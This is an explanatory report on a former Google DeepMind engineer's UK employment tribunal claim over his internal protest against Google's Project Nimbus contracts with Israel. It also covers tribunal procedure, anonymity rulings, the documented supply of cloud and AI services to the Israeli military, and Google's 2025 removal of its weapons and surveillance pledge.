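# The DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim against Google over protest at Israeli military contracts

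## The claim, the two accounts and how an employment tribunal works

A former AI research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has brought a claim against Google in the employment tribunals of England and Wales. An employment tribunal is a court-like body that decides disputes between workers and employers in Great Britain. The engineer, who is of Palestinian heritage and has kept his name out of the press, says he lost his job in autumn 2025 for protesting inside the company against its supply of cloud computing and AI technology to the Israeli military. Google rejects his account and, according to press reports, says he resigned.

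The engineer makes three claims. He alleges unfair dismissal under the Employment Rights Act 1996, meaning that Google ended his employment without a fair reason or procedure. He alleges whistleblowing detriment, meaning that Google treated him badly for telling colleagues and managers that it was failing in a legal obligation to prevent genocide. He also alleges discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 because of his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes.

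### From the flyers to the tribunal

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles, the published rules on its own use of AI, and dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The engineer objected to this change and to Google's existing sales to the Israeli state. The best known of these is Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract reportedly worth $1.2 billion, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services. The fullest account of his protest is *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a press release from Foxglove, the campaign group that supports him. He used internal discussion forums, email and flyers to question Google's support for forces that, in his view, were committing genocide.

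The flyers he handed out in DeepMind's London offices read "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and "Is your paycheck worth this?" IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee Protesting Tech* quotes both lines and takes its account of the claim from the Guardian. The published reports quote nothing else from the flyers and nothing from the forum posts, so it is unknown how much factual detail he gave his colleagues. That will matter because whistleblowing law protects disclosing information.

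His emails criticised the removal of the pledge and urged colleagues to consider joining a union. He had in mind United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The Indian broadcaster NDTV, also relying on the Guardian, places the emails after the flyers, while Foxglove lists the forums, emails and flyers without giving their order. He was also involved in a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, that called on Google to restore the pledge.

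Google's human resources (HR) department then asked him to a series of meetings. Foxglove says he came away with "the strong impression" that HR discouraged any communication that criticised the change to the AI Principles or linked Google UK to the war in Gaza. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* puts this more firmly, describing a single meeting at which he was "actively discouraged" from such communications. An impression is harder to prove than an instruction, and much may depend on what HR wrote down at the time.

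After the meetings he distributed more flyers, as well as posters, and then his job ended. He can argue from this sequence that Google first tried to quiet him and then dismissed him over the same message, while Google can argue, if its records support it, that he continued after HR had spoken to him about it. None of the four accounts dates any flyer, email or meeting, so nobody outside the case can tell whether days or months passed between the last warning, if it was one, and the last flyer.

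The claim became public on 20 May 2026, more than six months after he left. In the Guardian interview, as NDTV relayed it, he called work at a leading AI laboratory "a childhood dream" and said that he had come to feel he was "betraying humanity and your people". On 5 May, staff at DeepMind had asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, after 98% of CWU members there voted for the bid, though Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among employees generally. In its press release, Foxglove links the claim to the request for union recognition, and its co-executive director, Rosa Curling, presents the engineer's treatment as a reason why Google staff want a union.

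### Where the accounts conflict

The engineer says Google fired him for stating the obvious, that "our work on AI was sold to facilitate genocide". Curling calls what he did internal whistleblowing and accuses Google of trying to silence its staff. The engineer's lawyer is Michael Newman of Leigh Day. According to Leigh Day's *Michael Newman*, he has written on harassment law and given evidence to the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee. Newman argues that nobody should fear being sacked for saying that they should not be complicit in war crimes. These statements are advocacy, since Newman acts for the engineer and Foxglove campaigns for him, and neither has any duty to set out Google's side.

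Google has said little in reply. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts", but did not identify any fact as wrong and said the company would not comment further for the time being. The spokesperson added that Google respects every employee's right to join a union and would not dismiss an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies. That assurance covers only conduct that complies with company policy, and Google has not publicly said which policies it means or whether it thinks he broke one.

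That statement does not say that he resigned. The suggestion comes second-hand from IBTimes UK and NDTV, which both report that he disputes it. NDTV writes that he denied resigning voluntarily "as the company concluded", which suggests that Google inferred a resignation from something he said or did. Neither outlet explains what that was. Whether he resigned matters because someone who resigns freely ordinarily has no dismissal to complain of.

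The reports also disagree about when the job ended. Foxglove gives October 2025, while Computer Weekly, IBTimes UK and NDTV give September. IBTimes UK and NDTV draw on the same Guardian article, so they count as one source. Computer Weekly's piece closely follows Foxglove's press release, including the quotations, but gives a different month without explanation. Google may have told him in September that the job was ending and employed him until October, but this is a guess. The claim form should settle it.

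The accounts also differ on a smaller point, his role in the petition. Computer Weekly says he signed it, while Foxglove says he helped organise it. He may well have done both. The difference bears on whether Google had a reason to single him out, because managers might have noticed an organiser but would probably not have noticed one signature among several hundred.

The Guardian's report rests on the claim and an interview with the engineer, so everything published so far about the course of events comes from one side. Outlets agree on the flyers, the meetings and the later posters, which shows that he has told a fairly consistent story but does not independently confirm it.

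### How a tribunal case proceeds

Before starting a case, the claimant (the person bringing it) normally has to contact Acas, the state-funded service that conciliates disputes between employers, workers and unions in Great Britain. If the two sides settle there, Acas records the terms in a binding document called a COT3. *Employment Tribunal Rules & Procedures*, DavidsonMorris' guide for employers, explains that a COT3 prevents the claimant from taking further legal action on the same matter. The two sides can also settle at any later point, and all of this happens in private.

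If there is no settlement, the claimant sends the tribunal a claim form describing what happened and which rights the employer allegedly infringed. *The Employment Tribunal Procedure Rules 2024*, which took effect on 6 January 2025, govern the process from this point. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *New rules, same rules?* (2024), they largely repeat the 2013 rules with new numbering, so decisions on the older rules remain a good guide. The tribunal can reject a form that lacks the minimum information. Otherwise it sends a copy to the employer, who becomes the respondent and must answer on a response form.

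Both documents are subject to strict time limits, according to Brightmine, a reference service for HR departments. The limit for an unfair dismissal claim runs from the date the employment ends, so the disagreement over September and October could matter. A claim filed in time for a job that ended in late October might be late for one that ended in early September. The date on which the engineer filed his claim is not public, so it is unclear whether Google could argue that it was late.

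Tribunals do not routinely publish claim forms or responses, although a journalist may ask for copies. In May 2026 IBTimes UK wrote that Google had not yet submitted a detailed public response. Google may still have answered the claim by then, since it would normally have done so out of public view.

A judge then reads the claim and the response and may dismiss any part that has no reasonable prospect of success. The rest goes to case management, where the judge orders both sides to disclose relevant documents and exchange witness statements. This may be the most valuable stage for the engineer, because Google would have to hand over relevant notes of the HR meetings, the policies it relies on, and any record of the message or conduct it took to be a resignation.

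Some cases have a preliminary hearing. This may be a planning discussion, usually held in private, or a hearing, normally in public, to decide an issue that could narrow or end the case. For example, a judge might be asked to rule on whether the Equality Act protects the engineer's belief, or whether part of the claim was made too late. At this stage a judge can also strike out a hopeless argument, or make a party pay a deposit before continuing with a weak one.

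The final hearing is public unless the tribunal orders otherwise. Witnesses for each side give evidence and answer questions from the other side's lawyer, and members of the public attending can normally read the witness statements used as evidence. Someone from Google would, for the first time, have to explain under questioning how the job ended. The tribunal's judgment and written reasons then go on a public register that anyone can search online.

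The losing side can ask the tribunal to reconsider, or it can appeal to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), though only on points of law. The EAT does not hear the witnesses again, and it will not overturn a finding of fact merely because it would have reached a different one. Newman has predicted that this will be "an important case in showing the protections employees are entitled to". A win at the employment tribunal would draw attention and might influence how employers behave, but other employment tribunals would not have to follow it, as they would an EAT ruling.

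### Whether the engineer can stay anonymous

The engineer's anonymity is so far an informal matter between him, his supporters and the press. Foxglove says only that he is not sharing his name "at this stage". Google knows who he is. He needs an order from the tribunal to keep his name out of a public hearing and off the register.

According to the law firm Payne Hicks Beach, rule 49 lets a tribunal restrict what the public learns about a case where this is "necessary in the interests of justice" or to protect anyone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the right to private life. The tribunal must give full weight to the principle of open justice and to freedom of expression. It can also take steps short of full anonymity. The Tribunal Procedure Committee, which drafts the rules, has confirmed that a tribunal may order the removal of addresses and other personal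 details from the claim form.

The leading recent guidance comes from *XY v AB*, an appeal decided in 2025 in which Mr Justice Cavanagh drew 25 principles from earlier cases. Platts-Mills, who was counsel for the losing side, lists them in *John Platts-Mills in privacy appeal providing comprehensive guidance on Rule 49 Orders* (2025). Most are discouraging for someone in the engineer's position. Parties should expect their names to be made public, and wanting anonymity is not a reason to grant it. Anyone who asks for it must show by "clear and cogent evidence" that it is necessary. The tribunal first applies the common law test of strict necessity, then checks the result against Convention rights. It weighs privacy against free speech and the right to a fair hearing, and none of these automatically takes precedence. A claimant's case for anonymity is also slightly weaker than a respondent's,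 because the claimant chose to begin proceedings that normally take place in public.

He gets some help from the principle that temporary anonymity, such as until judgment, is easier to justify than permanent anonymity.

*XY v AB* ended with a permanent order, but the judge thought the facts unusual and perhaps extreme. A person accused of sexual misconduct obtained the order. According to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, the main reasons were that the woman who brought the claim had withdrawn it before anyone tested her evidence, had kept repeating the allegations in breach of earlier orders, and had falsely told others that she had won. Nothing reported about the engineer's case resembles these facts.

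A closer comparison is *F v J* (2025), in which a claimant feared that being publicly linked with his disability would damage his chances of employment. He had indicated that he would drop the claim if he could not be anonymous, but the tribunal refused him anonymity. He appealed successfully to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), arguing that the tribunal had wrongly demanded objective proof of his fears when it should have asked whether they had a reasonable basis (EAT, *F v J*, 2025). Employment Cases Update's summary of *F v J* (2025) explains that the tribunal had set too high a standard and had held his new job against him without asking whether the new employer knew of the disability. The EAT decided the matter itself and gave both parties anonymity.

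The engineer could make a similar argument about his job prospects, since he has publicly accused one of the largest employers in his field of assisting genocide, and he might add that he fears harassment. But the claimant in *F v J* wanted to keep a medical fact private, while the engineer expressed his views openly at work, on flyers, to the people most likely to encounter him again professionally. He would therefore need evidence of what further harm publication would cause. A tribunal should at least give him time to collect it. In another 2025 appeal, according to Employment Cases Update's summary of *DBP v Scottish Ambulance Service* (2025), the judge held that it was plainly wrong to refuse a claimant's request without a hearing for lack of medical evidence that she said she could obtain.

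An order anonymising the engineer would not necessarily conceal Google's name. The government's website lists an older, unrelated case as *MZ v Google UK Ltd and others*, though the listing gives no reason for using the claimant's initials.

### The case in December 2026

By early December 2026, news coverage had reported no hearing date, tribunal order or settlement, and had not named the engineer. This is weak evidence about what has happened in the case, because a case of this kind can spend many months in disclosure and case management without a public event, and newspapers can miss a short procedural judgment on the register. A private settlement is also possible, and might leave no public trace beyond a brief judgment dismissing a withdrawn claim.

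The "Google whistleblower" in the headlines of November 2026 is Sofia Liguori, a different DeepMind engineer from the one who brought the tribunal claim. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) profiled Liguori, a research engineer who returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and officially resigned on 20 October 2026. She told Breese that when she shared news articles about Project Nimbus on internal channels, Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking internal policies against "aggressive language". The other engineer, who left DeepMind only weeks after she returned, had used the same word in his flyers. If her account is right, Google had a rule it could have applied to him. It is not known whether Google did so, and Liguori is the only source for this description of the rule.

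The claim form, any response to it, and Google's policies on internal speech, including those it says are relevant here, are not public. Nor is the name of the Google company the engineer is suing, which the reports call simply "Google". His length of service is also not public, and it could decide part of the case, because in autumn 2025 an employee normally needed two years in the job to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. Claims of discrimination and whistleblowing detriment have no minimum length of service.

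## What Google supplies to the Israeli state and its military

The engineer's flyers said that Google was providing "military AI" to forces committing genocide. Whether those forces committed genocide is a legal question, but the rest of the accusation can be checked against the many internal Google and Israeli government documents that journalists have obtained since 2021. The documents leave little doubt that Israel's defence ministry and army are Google customers and that both have sought its AI services. They contain much less about what the army did with those services, so the accuracy of the accusation depends largely on what "military AI" means.

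### What "military AI" can mean

The published accounts of the claim do not explain what the engineer meant by the phrase. In a narrow sense, it covers systems built for fighting, such as software that proposes targets. Habsora, an Israeli example, runs hundreds of algorithms over intercepted communications, satellite images and similar data, and gives commanders the coordinates of possible targets. According to the January 2025 Washington Post article *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel's military after Hamas attack*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) developed Habsora internally, and it is unclear whether they used any commercial cloud service to do so.

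The products that Google is known to sell to Israel are general-purpose, and a hospital and an army can rent the same service. The most basic is cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and processing power in the supplier's data centres. Google also offers ready-made AI services. Some label what is in a photograph or follow an object through a video, while Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, can work with text, sound and images. On a broader reading, "military AI" includes any AI that an army uses for military work, whatever its designers intended.

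A general service can do such work even if no one at the supplier planned it. An army with thousands of hours of drone video can upload it to rented storage and run a standard image service to mark the frames that contain vehicles or people. Analysts then need to look at only those frames. If the standard service is too crude, the army can train a model on its own labelled pictures, using the supplier's tools and computers.

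According to The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022), Google limited its standard image service to detecting faces, not identifying them, but its AutoML product would let Israel train models on its own data for almost any purpose. A customer could also download the finished model and run it in the field on a device disconnected from the cloud, where Google could not monitor it.

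Suppliers tend to read their own role narrowly. Microsoft (2025), answering complaints from its own staff, wrote that armies typically run surveillance and operations on their own software or on applications from defence suppliers, and that it had made no such software for Israel's defence ministry. It also confirmed that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. But Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept in 2024 that providing infrastructure to those who make and use weapons arguably implicates Google in their operations, "however indirectly".

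A drawback of Suchman's reading is that it would also count companies that sell an army electricity or spreadsheets as military suppliers. A more useful test is probably whether the army used the AI for operational work such as surveillance or targeting, and whether the supplier knew. That test requires evidence about use, which the public record covers least.

### Project Nimbus: the deal and its customers

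The main contract is Project Nimbus. Israel's finance ministry announced on 21 April 2021 that it had chosen Amazon and Google over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021) dates the signing to late May. Both reports name the public sector and the military as customers, so the military's involvement was public from the start.

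Reuters gave $1.2 billion as the initial investment in data centres inside Israel, while later reports give it as the value of the contract and do not divide it between Google and Amazon. Orbach (2021), in *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, called Amazon the biggest winner. In an internal assessment from January 2021, Google estimated that an Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to the military, the financial sector and the drug company Teva. The Intercept obtained the assessment and described it in May 2025.

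Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from Israel's finance ministry. The finance ministry led the project, but KQED pointed out that the Israeli government also names the defence ministry and the IDF as partners in it.

The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) is based on a 63-page Israeli procurement document that lists the bodies that must use Nimbus for any cloud services they buy. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and two state-owned arms makers, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries. Rafael makes the Spike missile, and Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Heron drone that frequently carries it. Any office that prefers another supplier must ask two government committees for an exemption.

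The list does not require anyone to buy anything, or specify which services the arms makers would use or which of the two companies would provide them. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. Later articles make firmer claims, which the procurement document alone does not support. The Intercept wrote in May 2025 that Google sells cloud services to Israel Aerospace Industries through Nimbus, and Biddle (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the Nimbus contract supplies top weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools.

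Nimbus also includes an online store of other companies' software. Through Google, the store offers Foundry, a data analysis tool from the American defence contractor Palantir. Foundry has civilian and military customers, including the Royal Navy. The Intercept did not report which Israeli bodies, if any, had obtained it through Google.

### Terms that limit Google's control

A cloud company can normally suspend a customer's account if it objects to what the customer is doing, but Google seems to have given up most of that power under Nimbus. In May 2021 reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a finance ministry lawyer, whether the companies could shut down their services. He said that under the tender requirements "the answer is no", and that they could not refuse service to particular government bodies either, according to Data Center Dynamics, citing The Times of Israel. Two months later Boaz Maoz,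 who ran Google Cloud in Israel, told Orbach that only the Israeli state would decide what happened to its information. He said Google respected its employees' opinions, but they did not affect how it ran its business.

Google says publicly that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Its ordinary terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that, under the Israeli procurement document, only a set of "Adjusted Terms of Service" applies, and the government may make any use of any service in the supplier's catalogue. Israel's finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, so outsiders cannot tell how far they differ from the ordinary ones.

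Google's public position may still be partly right. A report that Google staff wrote after the company won the contract suggests that Israel accepted the acceptable use policy. But the staff also warned that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way most advantageous to the customer. Before the bid, Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, had told executives that they would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that Israel could change unilaterally.

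More of the contract came out in October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported on leaked finance ministry documents that included a finalised version. According to the +972 article, which The Wire republished, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If they do restrict it, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel accepted only a few limits: it must not break its own law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

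The leaked documents also describe a secret signal. If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must pay the Israeli government a sum within 24 hours. The amount is based on the country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels would mean Italy (+39). A company that believes the court's order forbids even this signal must pay 100,000 shekels.

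Neither company answered when the reporters asked whether it had ever used the signal. Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", but declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Although the arrangement has no direct bearing on AI, it suggests that Israeli officials foresaw foreign investigations into how they used the service and wanted to be warned about them.

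### Google's answer and the documents

Google has answered most questions about this work with a single sentence denying that Nimbus is directed at certain workloads, or computing jobs. *These mass, illegal firings will not stop us* (Berger, 2024) quotes the description of these as "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, also from April 2024, gives it as "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". TIME's version narrows the denial because it leaves out military jobs that are neither sensitive nor classified.

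Google does not deny in either version that the army is a customer. Both versions describe what the contract is "directed at", meaning its purpose, so they could be true even if the army used the service for something else.

The training materials that The Intercept published in 2022 do not contradict it. They came from a publicly accessible website for Nimbus users, whose address Jack Poulson of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry had found in Israeli contracting documents. They show that Nimbus offered Israel the full range of AI tools on Google Cloud, including face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis", which supposedly detects emotion in pictures, speech and writing. They also mention the defence ministry as an example of a body with its own training courses. But most of the material was standard training for Google Cloud customers anywhere, and none of it specified how an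 Israeli ministry would use the tools.

In one of the webinars, an audience member asked whether Nimbus could detect lies, and a Google engineer answered that in principle it could. Researchers have largely dismissed such lie detection as junk science, so the exchange is better evidence of how Google promotes Nimbus than of what Israel can do with it.

TIME's evidence is a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, almost six months into the war in Gaza. By then the defence ministry had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and wanted Google's consultants to help give multiple units access to it. Google was to charge more than $1 million, after a 15% discount under Nimbus. TIME's copy was unsigned, though a Google employee had noted on it that the parties would sign offline. The digital rights group EFF later wrote that Google had signed the deal, which is likely, but the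 draft doesn't confirm it.

The draft undermines another Google statement, given to TIME for an article published on 8 April. A spokesperson described the Nimbus customers as ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education", leaving out the defence ministry, with which Google was then negotiating a larger role. But the draft does not specify any military application, and TIME found no evidence that the army used Google Cloud to choose targets. The evidence therefore does not contradict Google's standard sentence, although that sentence is less informative than it sounds.

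According to internal documents that The Washington Post reported on in January 2025, an employee in Google's cloud division passed on urgent requests from the defence ministry for more access to Vertex in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Customers use Vertex to apply AI to their own data. The employee warned that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon. The documents also record further requests on behalf of the IDF in the spring and summer of 2024. In late November 2024, an employee asked for access to Gemini for the IDF, which wanted to build an AI assistant to process documents and audio.

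These documents show that Google staff worked to get AI to an army at war, and that the ministry was already using Vertex, since it wanted to expand that use. They do not record what the AI was for. An assistant that processes documents and audio might summarise meetings or sift intercepted calls. A senior IDF official told The Washington Post that the army had tested generative AI from several companies, partly for an audit of its own operations before the Hamas attack. Google declined to comment.

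According to internal reports that The Intercept described in May 2025, Nimbus would handle unclassified work for the defence ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, while classified work would go to a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google thus had grounds for saying that Nimbus was not meant for classified workloads. But the reports also cast doubt on Google's sentence, because Shin Bet is an intelligence service and it is hard to see how none of its computing jobs would be relevant to one. Google did not respond to a question about its involvement in Natrolite.

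The reports also show that Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and could not restrict what the defence ministry or Shin Bet moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, advised it to withhold AI from the Israeli military. Google's 2022 training materials suggest that it did not follow this advice. Google also planned a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearance, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company and take part in joint drills with security agencies. The drills were to deal with specific threats, so the team may have had more to do with protecting the service than with military operations.

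Google told its staff much the same thing as it told the press. At a meeting in October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company ensured that Nimbus complied with its AI Principles. Walker replied that everything on the public cloud was subject to Google's policies and that the contract was not designed for classified military information. In the parts of the transcript that The Intercept published, he did not mention the adjusted terms or the company's limited view of what Israel was doing.

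### The support request about drone footage

The closest match to the flyer's wording became public in February 2026, after the engineer had left. A former Google employee had filed a confidential complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in August 2025. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the complaint and the internal documents attached to it.

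In July 2024 someone with an IDF email address asked Google's cloud support staff for help with Gemini, which was sometimes failing to identify objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complainant says is an IDF contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the CloudEx employee reported that the problem had resolved itself.

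The complainant argues that Google misled investors by breaking its own AI Principles, which at the time still excluded weapons and some surveillance. Google denies this, saying that it gave standard help desk information in reply to a general question and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for "any meaningful usage".

Google's prices cast some doubt on that last point. Object tracking on its video intelligence service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute, so $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. The comparison is rough because the request concerned Gemini, not that service. Still, 39 hours would be enough for a serious trial, though far too little for an army's routine surveillance. The spending figure also covers only one account.

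Finding soldiers and armoured vehicles in aerial footage is military work in any ordinary sense, and this is the only published case in which documents show what a user with an IDF address was trying to do with Google's AI. The case appears to conflict with Google's standard statement, though The Washington Post did not establish that the account belonged to Nimbus. The complainant also says the work was connected to operations in Gaza, but cites no specific evidence.

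### What Microsoft did differently

Microsoft faced a similar accusation in 2025 and eventually cut off part of its service. In May it said internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review.

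On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work, including cybersecurity for Israel.

Smith's account of Microsoft's method weakens the argument that a supplier cannot know what its customers are doing. Microsoft reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, without reading any of the ministry's data, and found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Google must have comparable records, since it quoted the CloudEx account's monthly spending to rebut the SEC complaint. But Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain itself,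 and billing records would not show what a downloaded model did in the field.

Microsoft sold to the defence ministry on its standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and could enforce them. According to the leaked documents, the Nimbus contract forbids Google from doing the same. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted such conditions, according to an article republished by The Wire. If so, Google agreed to this lack of control to win the business. After Microsoft's decision, EFF wrote again to Google and Amazon about their human rights commitments, and reported that neither had given a substantive answer.

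Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the phone recordings to Amazon. A year later the newspaper reported that the army had transferred 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians by face recognition, according to Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026), a summary in Turkish. These reports concern Amazon, not Google, but they illustrate how ordinary cloud storage can become part of a surveillance system.

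### Whether the army used Google's AI in combat

Israeli officials and soldiers have said that Nimbus helped in the fighting, but have given few details. Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in early 2024 that "phenomenal things" were happening in the fighting thanks to Nimbus, but said he would not elaborate. A commander in the army's computing unit credited the technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Several unnamed security sources told +972 Magazine that the army had extensively used Nimbus infrastructure, including the data centres that Google and Amazon built.

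These people were in a position to know, and their accounts agree. But they were speaking about Google and Amazon together, so all of the combat use they described could have run on Amazon's servers. Officials may also exaggerate when praising their own government's expensive project.

Breese, citing the New York Times and an American legal campaign group, writes that the defence ministry used the Nimbus AI tools to identify and surveil Palestinians. According to EFF's account of the reports on face recognition in Gaza, however, the army used Corsight software together with the face-matching feature in Google Photos. The source was an anonymous Israeli official. Anyone can use Google Photos, so the army would not have needed Nimbus or any help from Google. When The Intercept asked Google in 2024 whether it allowed this use, the company would not say.

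The engineer complained that "our work on AI" was sold to facilitate genocide, so it matters whether the models came from DeepMind. Gemini did come from DeepMind, and the documents show that a user with an IDF address tried it on aerial footage in July 2024 and that the IDF wanted more access that November. No published document shows that Gemini or any other DeepMind model selected a target, guided a strike or was running in any system that did, and none shows that Google built a weapon for Israel.

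Newspaper reports public by the spring of 2025 could have supported the engineer's flyer if "military AI" means AI that Google supplied to an army. If it means AI that the army used in combat, he would need evidence that nobody has published. Disclosure in his case might not produce that evidence, because under the contract it agreed to, Google sees very little of what the army does.

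## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance and its removal in 2025

The pledge that the engineer wanted Google to restore dates from 2018, when staff objected to its work for the US military. In September 2017 Google had signed a contract with the Defense Department for Project Maven, which let the department use Google's AI tools to analyse drone footage.

### Project Maven and the 2018 list

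About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against Maven in April 2018, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints in full. They described Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine" that would detect vehicles and other objects in the footage and track their movements. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that her assurance ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those purposes. They asked Google to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

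Google gave way on the first demand. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that the contract would lapse when it ran out in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On the second demand, staff got less than they had asked for. The AI Principles, which Google published a few days later, set out seven objectives, such as being "socially beneficial", and four kinds of AI that the company would not "design or deploy":

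1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a "material risk of harm", Google would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them.
3. Technologies for surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, whether they gather the information or use it.
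4. Technologies with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Directly below the list, Google wrote that it would keep working with governments and armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. The pledge therefore did not rule out military work, and it ruled out surveillance only when it broke international norms. Critics have sometimes overstated the pledge. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), for example, describes the old principles as excluding AI whose primary purpose is surveillance.

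Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. But a PDF edition, Google's *AI Principles*, adds below the four exclusions that "this list may evolve".

### The promise to DeepMind and the 2024 letter

DeepMind's staff had some reason to expect more. TIME reported in August 2024 that when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never serve military or surveillance purposes. They had also hoped an independent ethics board would oversee how Google used the technology. The board met only once, and Google's general AI Principles took its place. If that is right, DeepMind had exchanged a broad promise for a narrow one years before 2025. The terms of the 2014 sale are not public, so it is unclear whether the promise was part of a contract, or who could have enforced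 it once Google owned the company.

TIME reported mainly on a letter dated 16 May 2024, which nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed. They wrote that any involvement with armies and weapons makers went against the laboratory's mission and the AI Principles. They cited press reports about Project Nimbus but said their concern was not the geopolitics of any particular conflict. They asked managers to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a new body to prevent such use in future.

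Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting that June. According to notes that TIME saw, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers were bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Her point about the terms looks weak given the Nimbus documents that journalists obtained later, which bar Google from cutting Israel off even for breaking them.

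### What Google removed and what replaced it

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote towards the end of *Responsible AI*, a blog post about the company's annual report on the subject, that Google was updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that the exclusions had been removed, and the post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

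*Our AI Principles*, the current text on Google's website, contains no replacement for the exclusion of weapons, and none for the exclusion of surveillance unless one counts a general line about promoting privacy and security. The exclusion of harmful technologies largely remains, because Google still undertakes to develop AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

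Google replaced the exclusion based on international law with a procedural commitment to use human oversight, due diligence and feedback so that its AI fits "user goals", social responsibility and the accepted principles of international law and human rights. When the user is an army at war, its goals may conflict with international law, and Google does not say which should come first.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and describes the change as a significant erosion of Google's commitment not to be complicit in violations. This may overstate the strength of the old wording, which excluded only technologies whose *purpose* was contrary to international law. Hardly any commercial product has such a purpose. Hassabis and Manyika wrote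 that Google's work would "stay consistent with" the same principles, which on its face covers more, but Google no longer names anything it will refuse to build.

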